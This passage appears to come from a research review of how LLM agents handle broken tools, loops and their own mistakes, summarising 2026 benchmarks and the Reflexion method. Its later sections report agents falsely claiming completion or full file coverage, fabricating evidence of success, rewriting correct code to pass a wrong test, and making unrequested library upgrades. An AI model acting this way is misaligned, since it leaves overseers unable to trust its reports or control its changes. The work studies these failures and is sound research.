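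The last row is the strongest evidence for their view. ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object or putting it somewhere, and they share most of their actions. Yet every model failed almost completely when both examples came from a different type. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object in a place and then had to put two objects there, and its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating similar examples instead of reasoning about the task.

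The evidence about the thoughts is more mixed. Three of the models did about as well or better when the thoughts contained nothing useful, but Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four, dropped from 57% to 30%. GPT-4 and Claude each attempted only 60 tasks, so Claude's drop from 56.6% to 50% when the thoughts moved to the start is a difference of four tasks. The models in that experiment still saw the result of each action, so it casts doubt on the value of thinking between actions, but not on the value of seeing the results.

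The original examples contained no invalid actions. For the row with failed actions, Verma and colleagues included two, along with the game's reply that nothing had happened. All three GPT models improved, and GPT-4 more than doubled its score. Verma and colleagues did not test why, but the models may have learned what a failed action looks like and that the task continues after it.

### From prompts to native tool use

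Today's agents seldom need worked examples, because developers train models to use tools. The harness sends the model a list of tools, with a description of each tool and its inputs. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call in a fixed format. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues. A reasoning model reasons before the call, so the sequence of thought, action and observation is the same as in ReAct.

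Yao and colleagues found early evidence that training helps. When they only prompted the smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worse than the three other methods tested. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method used with the 62-billion-parameter model.

The objection about worked examples therefore does not directly apply to current agents. In the ToolMaze tests described below, the prompts gave instructions but no examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed 77% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. Agents may still have a related weakness. If models do best on tasks that resemble their training, an agent that has mostly practised with working tools might handle broken ones badly.

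### Breaking tools on purpose

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail* with ToolMaze, a benchmark released in June 2026. They wrote 270 simulated tools, for jobs such as checking the weather, converting currencies and booking flights, and used AI models to combine them into 400 tasks. Each task comes in five versions, one without faults and four that each have a different kind of fault.

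| Fault | What the agent sees | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and transient | An error message on the first call only, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Call the tool again |
| Explicit and permanent | An error message on every call, such as "Tool Permanently Removed" | Use another tool, or stop and report the problem if there is none |
| Silent and transient | A well-formed but wrong result on the first call only | Notice the problem and call the tool again |
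| Silent and permanent | A well-formed but wrong result on every call | Notice the problem, then use another tool or stop |

The tasks also differ in how many ways there are around a fault. A quarter of them have only one path. In another quarter, one step has a simple substitute. The third quarter requires replacing one sequence of tools with another, and the last combines several such choices. When there are alternatives, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent cannot avoid it by luck.

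ToolMaze measures recovery separately from task success. Its recovery rate is the share of runs that reached the fault in which the agent responded correctly, by retrying, finding another path or stopping when no path existed. An agent can recover and still fail the task because of a later mistake.

The recovery cost measures wasted effort. If c is the number of tool calls the agent made from the fault to the end, and c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, the cost of a successful run is

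1 − c*/max(c, c*)

An agent that makes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A run that reaches the fault and then fails has a cost of 1. A run that never reaches the fault counts as 0 in the average, so a weak model can look efficient. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from more of the permanent silent faults than the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (12% against 9%), but its average cost was higher (0.88 against 0.68). The smaller model more often failed before it reached the fault.

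Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a warning in the prompt that tools might fail. With the warning, the models recovered from an average of 81% of explicit transient faults and 38% of explicit permanent ones. When the faults were silent, these rates fell to about 28% and 18%. The drop was smaller for permanent faults partly because recovery from them was already poor.

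The explicit transient fault is the easiest kind to recover from, because it always disappears on the second call. A real outage might last for minutes. The silent faults were also easier to spot than many real ones, because Zhu and colleagues told the model that generated them to make them obvious to a reader. Examples included a negative price, a count of ten items next to an empty list, and Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. In the web shop, a price of 1,250 euros for an article that should cost 12.50 is harder to catch, because some articles do cost that much.

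### The effect of a warning

Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the nine models, at 77%. Faults reduced that rate sharply unless the prompt included a warning about them.

| Fault | Success without warning | Success with warning | Recovery without warning | Recovery with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit and transient | 49.0% | 75.5% | 60% | 91% |
| Explicit and permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 28% | 39% |
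| Silent and transient | 5.8% | 27.8% | 5% | 30% |
| Silent and permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 7% | 27% |

Without the warning, the model lost more than a third of its successes to a fault that one repeated call would have fixed, compared with almost none when it had the warning. The model could evidently retry a failed call, but often did not by default.

The warning told the model that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and asked it to check whether each result was complete and plausible. It also mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and told the model to stop and report the problem if nothing did. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained even more from the warning on silent transient faults, where its success rate rose from 6.8% to 43.3%. Models can therefore recognise many of these wrong results when they look for them. But even with the warning, every model did worse on silent faults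 than when all the tools worked.

Some of the gain came from models stopping when no working path was left. If a tool fails permanently on a task with only one path, ToolMaze counts stopping and reporting the failure as success, and the warning tells the model to do that. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this explains the whole improvement on explicit permanent faults, from 30% to 42.5%. Its success rate rose from 9% to 60% on single-path tasks but stayed at about 37% on tasks with an alternative path. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did get better at finding other paths, and its success rate on tasks with an alternative rose from 34% to 46%.

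Agents cope best when a broken tool has a direct substitute. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 61% of explicit permanent faults in tasks with a simple substitute, but from 35% when it had to replace one sequence of tools with another. Replacing a sequence requires revising the plan, which some systems assign to a separate planner.

### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the results of six open-weight models and report that the recovery rate improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than success on undisturbed tasks. For every tenfold increase in parameters, success on undisturbed tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88.

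This is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The six models come from four developers and differ in their training as well as their size. Only the Qwen3.5 family appears in two sizes. With the standard prompt, its 397-billion-parameter model solved 42.0% of the undisturbed tasks and its 35-billion-parameter model solved 41.5%, and both recovered from about 30% of faults. The slopes therefore come mostly from differences between model families.

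The two measures also start from different levels. With the standard prompt, the six models averaged about 55% on undisturbed tasks and 30% on recovery. Relative to those averages, success grew roughly twice as fast as recovery, rather than 3.66 times as fast. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a high score with working tools does not guarantee good recovery. GLM-5.1 solved 76% of the undisturbed tasks, far more than the larger Qwen model, but its recovery rate was about the same.

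ToolMaze also stops every agent after 25 steps. Most tasks need between five and eleven tool calls, which leaves room for several failed attempts. But the longest need up to 15, and on those the limit could turn a slow recovery into a failure.

### Finding a longer way round

Liu, Lin and colleagues (June 2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, gave agents up to 100 turns, and their results suggest that extra time alone helps little. The benchmark has 327 online shopping tasks and 1,665 tools. An agent sees none of the tools at first. It has to describe the information it has or wants, and a search returns up to 30 matching tools. Every task needs at least five different tool calls, and some calls depend on the results of earlier ones. For instance, an agent might need to find an order number before it can look up a refund.

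Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty or misleading ones, always leaving at least one working route to the answer. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

The fall to 11.4% does not measure recovery alone, because a longer route gives an agent more chances to make a mistake even if every tool works. In the undisturbed tests, accuracy also tended to fall as the shortest solution got longer. An agent that started on the longest route, with no broken tools, might also do badly.

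Wrong values again did more harm than error messages. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement tool. One returned an error, another returned a wrong value, and the third did a related but different job, such as looking up an order's status instead of a refund's. All four models in this comparison did worst with wrong values. Agents almost never used the third kind, because they could tell from the descriptions that these tools did a different job.

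After a silent failure, the agents passed the wrong value to another tool in 42% of cases. The rate was 56% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of these values were absurd, such as a refund status of "tuna". The agents never passed an error message to another tool, but they did not always abandon their approach after seeing one. They sometimes went on to search for tools that needed the information the failed call had not provided.

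Agents also failed when no one had tampered with the tools they needed. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures in the standard test, it made some progress, took a step that did not help, and then never made progress again. Before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the search had already returned at least one tool that would have moved the task forward. The agents tended to pick tools from their latest searches and overlook those they had found earlier. This is a problem of choosing the next step, which more searching does not solve.

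Liu and colleagues also tried making agents persist. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, they told it to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models improved by less than five percentage points. The message came only when the answer was wrong, so it gave the agents information they would not normally have. But it did not identify the error, and the agents rarely found it.

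The models also failed in different ways. In the standard test, GPT-5.4 ended 77% of its failed runs by reporting that it could not find the answer, although the prompt described every task as solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 59% of its failures and Llama-3.3-70B in 82%. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without success in 91% of its failures. The benchmark counts all of these equally as failures, but a customer may act on a false answer, whereas they can ask a person for help if the agent reports that it could not find a refund.

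### Going round in circles

Endless searching resembles the loops that Yao and colleagues saw in 2022. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) found loops in much stronger models. In its game, a model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by following links. At each step, it is given the titles of up to 50 links and chooses one, for at most 30 steps. No tool ever fails, so the model has to detect on its own that its route is not working.

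The models did well on short routes. Gemini 3.1 won 96% of the games in which the target was three or four links away, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 91%. When the target was seven or eight links away, Gemini won 29% and Claude won 16%.

Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found loops in 66% and 61% of them. In nearly all of the games with loops, the model's reasoning mentioned that it had returned to an earlier page, but it often kept going back and forth between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps instead of trying a new strategy. These percentages overstate how common loops are in general, because half of the games were failures.

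Gemini 3 looped in 86% of the hardest games and won only 10% of those, but it won all the others. However, Ziomek and colleagues counted any return to an earlier page as a loop, and going back can be a sensible way to leave a dead end. Some of the link between looping and losing also comes from the game's rules, because a game ends as soon as the player wins, while a losing game continues for all 30 steps and gives the model more chances to revisit a page.

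The prompt may have made loops more likely. At each step, it listed the pages the model had visited but left out the model's earlier reasoning, so a model that had decided to try a different topic next would have had to decide that again on the following page. An agent that keeps notes might do better, although Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad test shows that notes do not always help.

When a tool fails, an agent stuck in a loop usually keeps calling it. Retrying is the right response only if the fault is temporary, and the agent may not know whether it is. The error message often makes this clear, as with "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Tool Permanently Removed". A harness can also stop an agent that keeps making the same call, as Khanal and colleagues' harness did, but a strict limit would also stop an agent that was right to wait for a service to return.

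### Newer models over seven hours

The tests with broken tools used models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with Gemini 4 Argon and 11 other models. Each model controlled a character in a shared survival game for seven hours through Claude Code, a general-purpose programming harness. The characters had to find food, make equipment, build shelters and fight monsters. The agents could give commands one at a time or write programs that kept running between model calls.

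Most agents eventually recovered when the game signalled a problem. Every agent whose character began to starve found food, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground later found a valid site. All but one of the agents that ran out of materials or lost a fight later made an item or won a fight.

Recovery could take hundreds of attempts. MiMo-v2.6-pro received 468 rejections for unsuitable building sites before it succeeded. Lin and colleagues report that stronger agents used the rejection messages to correct their programs quickly, while weaker ones often repeated attempts until something worked. Hundreds of failed attempts in a game waste only time and computing power, but with a real service they could use up a quota, lock an account or create duplicate orders.

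The agents did worse at steps that no error message prompted them to take. Ten of the 14 learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal. Twelve filled at most two of their character's five equipment slots, and 11 got no further than the second floor of the dungeon. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, reached the fifth floor and defeated two of the game's bosses.

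The clearest example is a door lock. Five agents finished all 37 pieces of a shelter, and the game's guide explained on the same page how to add a lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder added one, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on once the counter showed 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused during hundreds of gathering and building actions, but that a small final step without its own counter was easy to forget.

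The two agents that left their doors unlocked may have forgotten to lock them, or they may have decided that other activities mattered more, since the agents were free to choose their own goals. The results also come from a single run, in which agents that spent time building had less time to fight. Because Lin and colleagues did not make the game return false information, the experiment cannot show whether the newer models are better at catching silent faults. It does show that some of the strongest models of late 2026 can treat a job as finished when the visible counter is full, even though the instructions list one more step.

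## Whether agents notice their own mistakes

In the ToolMaze tests, agents usually missed a wrong tool result, even after a warning that tools might fail. Agents get no such warning about their own mistakes, many of which produce no error message. Researchers have studied these mistakes by reading records of real runs step by step, marking where each run first went wrong, and checking whether the agent noticed. Agents miss many of their mistakes, and whether they still solve the task depends heavily on outside feedback, such as a test suite. When they fail, they often report success.

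### Marking the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each of their 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were tasks at a computer terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. Two annotators searched each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators agreed slightly better on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) than on which step it was. In the software and terminal runs, all the remaining steps are also labeled correct or incorrect.

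Two AI judges then read what the agent wrote after its first mistake and recorded whether it ever acknowledged going wrong. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the first one. When they did notice, an error message was usually the reason. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The judges relied only on the agent's written reasoning, so an agent that noticed and fixed a mistake without mentioning it would count as having missed it. These rates therefore partly reflect how much each model writes down. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on noticing and recovery "directional" because the samples are smaller than for their other results. The models are also fairly old. The software and terminal runs used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and three open-weight models of about the same age.

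### What feedback contributes

The 30.5% is an average over software agents, which overlooked most of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, and terminal agents, which usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. The average is closer to the terminal agents' rate because about three quarters of the runs with a mistake were terminal runs.

When an agent has tests to run, it can recover from a mistake without writing that it made one. It edits the code, reruns the failing test and sees it pass. At a terminal, every command can finish without reporting an error even though the result is wrong. An agent that suspects a problem there may have no ready-made way to check its repair.

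Within each kind of work, noticing the first mistake made almost no difference to whether agents solved the task. Terminal agents solved it in 18% of runs when they noticed and in 16% when they did not. For software agents both figures were 76%, slightly above their overall rate of 72%, so this comparison evidently leaves some runs out. Most of the noticed mistakes were in terminal work, where agents seldom recovered anyway, so pooling the two kinds of work would misleadingly suggest that noticing a mistake makes failure more likely.

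Good tests may not be the whole explanation. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that about three quarters of the software runs without a labelled mistake succeeded, barely more than the 72% of runs with one. On terminal tasks, about half of the runs without a labelled mistake succeeded, compared with 19% of those with one. Software agents may have used the tests to repair nearly all the harm from their mistakes, or many of those mistakes may have done little harm.

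*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on developing software features in two to ten stages, each building on the agent's own code from the stage before. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 22.6% of the time after a failed stage and 70.2% of the time after a successful one. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of the features.

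Some of the gap between 22.6% and 70.2% is probably due to some features being harder than others, since a feature that an agent gets wrong at one stage is likely to be hard at the next. The agents could also write and run their own tests, so they had some feedback. Even so, some of the strongest current models almost never found their earlier errors when nobody told them a stage had failed.

Agents can fail to notice that a task has failed even when they are told about each failed action. For example, a robot arm can carry out every movement correctly and still put the wrong object in the box. *RUIBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In one comparison, 87.5% of failed attempts ended with the agent claiming that it had completed the task. Telling the agent whenever an action failed lowered this to 81.2%, and retrying failed actions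 automatically lowered it to 75.0%, but the retries did not raise the success rate.

### Short bouts of wrong steps

Rahman and colleagues also found from their step labels that mistakes cluster. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One error may cause the next, but some stretches of a task may also be harder than others. An AI judge classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new and the rest as consequences of earlier mistakes. In the last third, it classed 39% as new, so inherited errors seem to make up a larger share as a run goes on.

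These figures might suggest that an agent stays lost once it goes wrong, but the bouts of wrong steps are short. If another wrong step follows a share q of all wrong steps, then the remaining share, 1 − q, each end a bout. The average length of a bout is therefore

1/(1 − q)

This gives about 1.7 steps for software (1/0.596) and 2.4 steps for terminal tasks (1/0.419).

Terminal agents usually returned to sensible steps after two or three wrong ones, yet 81% of the runs in which they made a mistake failed. This is possible because the annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, so a step could count as sensible even if it relied on a damaged file or a false belief. In the web shop example, the agent makes one wrong edit and then reasonably reruns the test, so the bout of wrong steps ends after one step even though the price function is still wrong.

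Short bouts also help explain why the last step of a failed run usually looks correct. It did in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs (71% for software tasks and 88% for terminal tasks).

An agent's mistake can stay hidden for many steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 terminal runs by seven models, mostly from 2025. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run. They marked the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined the failure. In half of the 1,184 failed runs, this error came by step 7. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps.

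In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's directory failed without printing anything. The agent took the empty output as success and built the whole site in the wrong place. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository and the version-control program found no repository there. Printing the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

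### Evidence that agents did not use

Agents sometimes ignore evidence of a mistake that is already in the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched their 95 failed runs for contrary evidence, meaning any message or result that contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure became visible. They found some in 68 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The 41 and 19 runs together make up 88% of those with contrary evidence.

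An agent or tool explicitly flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. In 17 of these, the agent that made the mistake or the agent coordinating the team flagged it. But none of the 34 responses fully removed the damaged state, and only four removed part of it.

The sample contains only failed runs, and an AI model annotated them. The runs came from older multi-agent systems, mostly Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Some of the failures had a cause outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the source collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

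Zhao and colleagues studied both successful and failed runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs.

Part of this gap comes from how Zhao and colleagues counted responses. They included only those made before the run became unrecoverable, defined as the point after which the agent made no correct repair. Half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12, often before any error was visible, so many of those agents had no chance to respond in time. The annotators may also have read a response more generously when they knew the run had succeeded.

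Newer models also explain away signs of error. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got an invalid number where the documentation called for a zero. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test for an email command with the arguments in the wrong order. It then changed its correct code to match the test, although the official specification was in its workspace.

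A separate observer can often see what the agent missed. *RUIBench* gave a fresh AI judge only the last camera images that the robot-controlling agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of completion and 80.9% of Codex's. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another look, and Codex had made 92.1% of its false claims that way. The result resembles the self-correction blind spot, in which models overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. But the judge also had an easier job, because it only had to assess the outcome.

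### When agents check their own work

Agents can miss their mistakes even when they check their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on terminal tasks. They located the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began checking it.

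| What Luo and colleagues measured | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Check exposes an error when the solution is wrong | 61.4% |
| Agent repairs the error after exposing it | 49.4% |
| Solution is wrong when the check reports an error | 92.7% |
| Solution is correct when the check reports no error | 51.5% |

When an agent's own check found an error, the error was nearly always real, but almost half of the solutions that passed the check were wrong. Agents found and fixed about 30% of their wrong first solutions (the detection rate multiplied by the repair rate). Long tasks require a much higher rate, but the fixes still helped, and the average success rate rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

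Luo and colleagues ran all ten models in the same harness, which may have affected how often the models checked their work. The study's detection rate is much higher than the one in seven that Rahman and colleagues found for unprompted noticing, but the two rates measure different things. Luo and colleagues counted deliberate checks of a finished solution, including those that produced an error message.

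An agent's check can miss an error because it rests on the same misunderstanding as the solution. If the agent in the web shop treats every comma as a thousands separator, it will write a test that expects "12,50" to become 1,250, and its faulty function will pass. Zeng and colleagues found this pattern in current models. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout program that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests.

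Successful and failed runs of the same steps differed mainly in what the agent compared its work with. In a task on encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent test program from a package it found on the machine and fixed the bugs this exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version against only one existing program, and failed. When GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library that nobody had asked it to change, two web requests began to behave differently. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared its program with the original, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade.

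### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent that knows something is wrong still has to find the cause. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to tell an agent that it made a mistake, and how much it helps to tell it where and what the mistake was. They collected 619 failed runs by six models working mainly from screenshots on long tasks in ordinary desktop applications. They then put each model back into its own failed runs, from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. From there, the model continued once without help, once after being told that an earlier step was wrong, and once after being told the location and type of the mistake.

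Without help, the models noticed that something was wrong in only 20% to 38% of these attempts. Rahman and colleagues found that computer-use agents usually notice, but their agents typed commands at a terminal, which often return an error message. On a desktop, a wrong figure in a document looks much like a correct one, and about 60% of the mistakes became apparent only at the last step.

The three strongest models, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, recovered from errors in 18.0% of attempts without help. Telling them that an error existed raised the recovery rate by 6.3 percentage points, while telling them its location raised it by 18.8 points, so finding the error was a bigger obstacle than learning that one existed. Even when told where the error was, these models failed in more than 60% of attempts.

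Recovery also depended on the type of mistake. When the models took over immediately after the mistake, they recovered without help 48 times. Of these recoveries, 33 were from slips such as a wrong click, and none were from planning mistakes. A general warning helped mostly with misread information, because the agent then reread it. Pointing out the mistake's location helped mostly with bad plans. Hu and colleagues ran each condition only once per starting point, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

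Outside judges also have trouble finding the mistake. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six models to name the first wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding the step 26.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, at 32.3%. The models did better on the much shorter science runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63.2% of the time. On software runs, GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake 48.7% of the time, which might be enough to show an agent where to look.

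The models were also unreliable at the easier job of saying whether a run contained any mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the faulty runs, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. These models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so current models may do better.

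Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to label every step of a run. It has 4 billion parameters and learned from 1,904 labelled runs, first by imitating written analyses and then by reinforcement learning. The reward needed care because most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correctly, and R_i the share of incorrect steps it catches. A model that calls every step correct has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0. If the reward were the average of the two, it would earn 0.5 without finding a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues used the product instead, so this strategy earns nothing for its step labels. For a run with a mistake, the full reward is

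0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × v

where v is 1 if Scout is right that the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise.

Scout located first mistakes better than the larger models did, and Rahman and colleagues used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time. A single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 succeeded 81.8% of the time, a difference of seven or eight tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, the rate was 84.3%. The benefit was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent.

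In these tests, Scout scored finished attempts and the harness kept the highest-scoring one. Scout did not help any agent repair a mistake, and choosing among attempts cannot help if they all fail. The method also needs several attempts from a clean start, which is hard to arrange if, for example, the first attempt has already overwritten prices in a live database.

Catching a mistake during a run would be more useful, but it is also harder. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs and asked whether each was already beyond recovery. Given only the task's name, it identified 18.2% of the runs that were beyond recovery, and adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, because a run can look orderly to someone who doesn't know what the agent was supposed to deliver.

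### Reports of success

A person who delegates a task may see only the agent's final report. Zeng and colleagues examined 2,157 such reports from their long software projects. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent said the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. Only 3% of the reports gave the time limit as a reason for stopping.

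An agent's claim that it had completed a step was therefore weak evidence that the step was correct. Of the steps that agents reported as complete with no stated shortcoming, 57% failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Some models' reports were much more informative than others'. For Claude Opus 5.5, 26% of the steps it reported as complete failed, compared with 43% of its steps overall. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports were almost no help in judging whether the work was correct.

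An agent that reports success after missing a subtle bug may simply be mistaken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested claims that an agent could check against its own record. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or did not mention the gap.

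Claude Opus 5 always said something about how much it had read, but not always truthfully. Of its 61 incomplete reviews, it admitted the gap in 25 and falsely claimed to have read everything in 36. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Some agents invent evidence of success, which Zhao and colleagues found in 26% of their failed terminal runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the run never recovered, so it usually covered up a failure that had already happened.

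## Self-reflection: writing down what went wrong and trying again

Self-reflection tends to help when an external signal shows that an attempt failed and the agent can start over. Without that signal, a model asked to reconsider its work often keeps its mistakes and sometimes abandons a correct answer.

### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version of self-reflection. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a reflection model writes about the failure. The actor and the reflection model are language models with different prompts, while the evaluator can be an ordinary program.

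1. The actor attempts the task. For tasks with many actions, it is a ReAct agent.
2. The evaluator reads the trajectory and gives it a score, which is often just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt passed, the loop ends.
4. If it failed, the reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short account of the mistake and of what to do instead.
5. The harness stores this account in the agent's memory, which usually holds only the last one to three reflections.
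6. The harness resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the reflections in its context.

The model's weights never change. Everything the agent learns from a failure is in the stored text.

In one example from ALFWorld, the text-based household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1, next to a lamp. It took the mug and went looking for a lamp elsewhere. At desk 2 it wrote that it had found one, although there was none, and twice tried to switch it on without success. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

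The diagnosis in this reflection is doubtful. Looking for the mug first did no harm, and the agent failed because it overlooked the lamp beside the mug. But the reflection also recorded where the lamp was, which was enough for the next attempt to succeed. Some of Reflexion's benefit can therefore come from remembering facts about the environment, even if the agent misunderstands its mistake.

### A success signal and a fresh start

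The loop depends on an evaluator that can tell success from failure. ALFWorld reports when a task is complete, and a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one. For programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests of its own. Many real tasks provide no such signal, and an agent's own checks are a poor substitute. In Luo and colleagues' terminal tasks, almost half of the solutions that passed the agent's check were wrong, and Reflexion would have stopped at each of them.

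The loop also needs the environment to reset between attempts. When ALFWorld resets, the mug and the lamp go back to desk 1. In the web shop, the wrong prices would still be in the database, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be fully undone. An agent on a single long run may get neither a reset nor feedback on whether it succeeded until the work is over.

### The original results

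In ALFWorld, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. A ReAct agent that got the same resets but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and scored 22 percentage points lower. Both agents' scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they resemble pass@12 and are a poor measure of reliability on a single attempt.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised the accuracy of a ReAct agent built on GPT-4 from 39% to 51%. Shinn and colleagues also tested a version that supplied the relevant passages. In that version, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher when the agent saw a written reflection along with its last failed attempt than when it saw the attempt alone.

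Reflexion's programming results depend heavily on its evaluator, which in this case is a set of tests the model writes itself. On the Python problems in HumanEval, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%, but on MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, so Reflexion stopped revising too early much more often on MBPP.

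Shinn and colleagues tested their method on 50 hard programming problems in Rust, removing one part at a time. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems alone and 68% with the full method. Reflection without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the model could not tell when a program was already correct and broke it with further changes. With tests but no written reflection, the score was 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. This suggests that reflection and tests help only when used together, though each 8-point difference amounts to just four problems.

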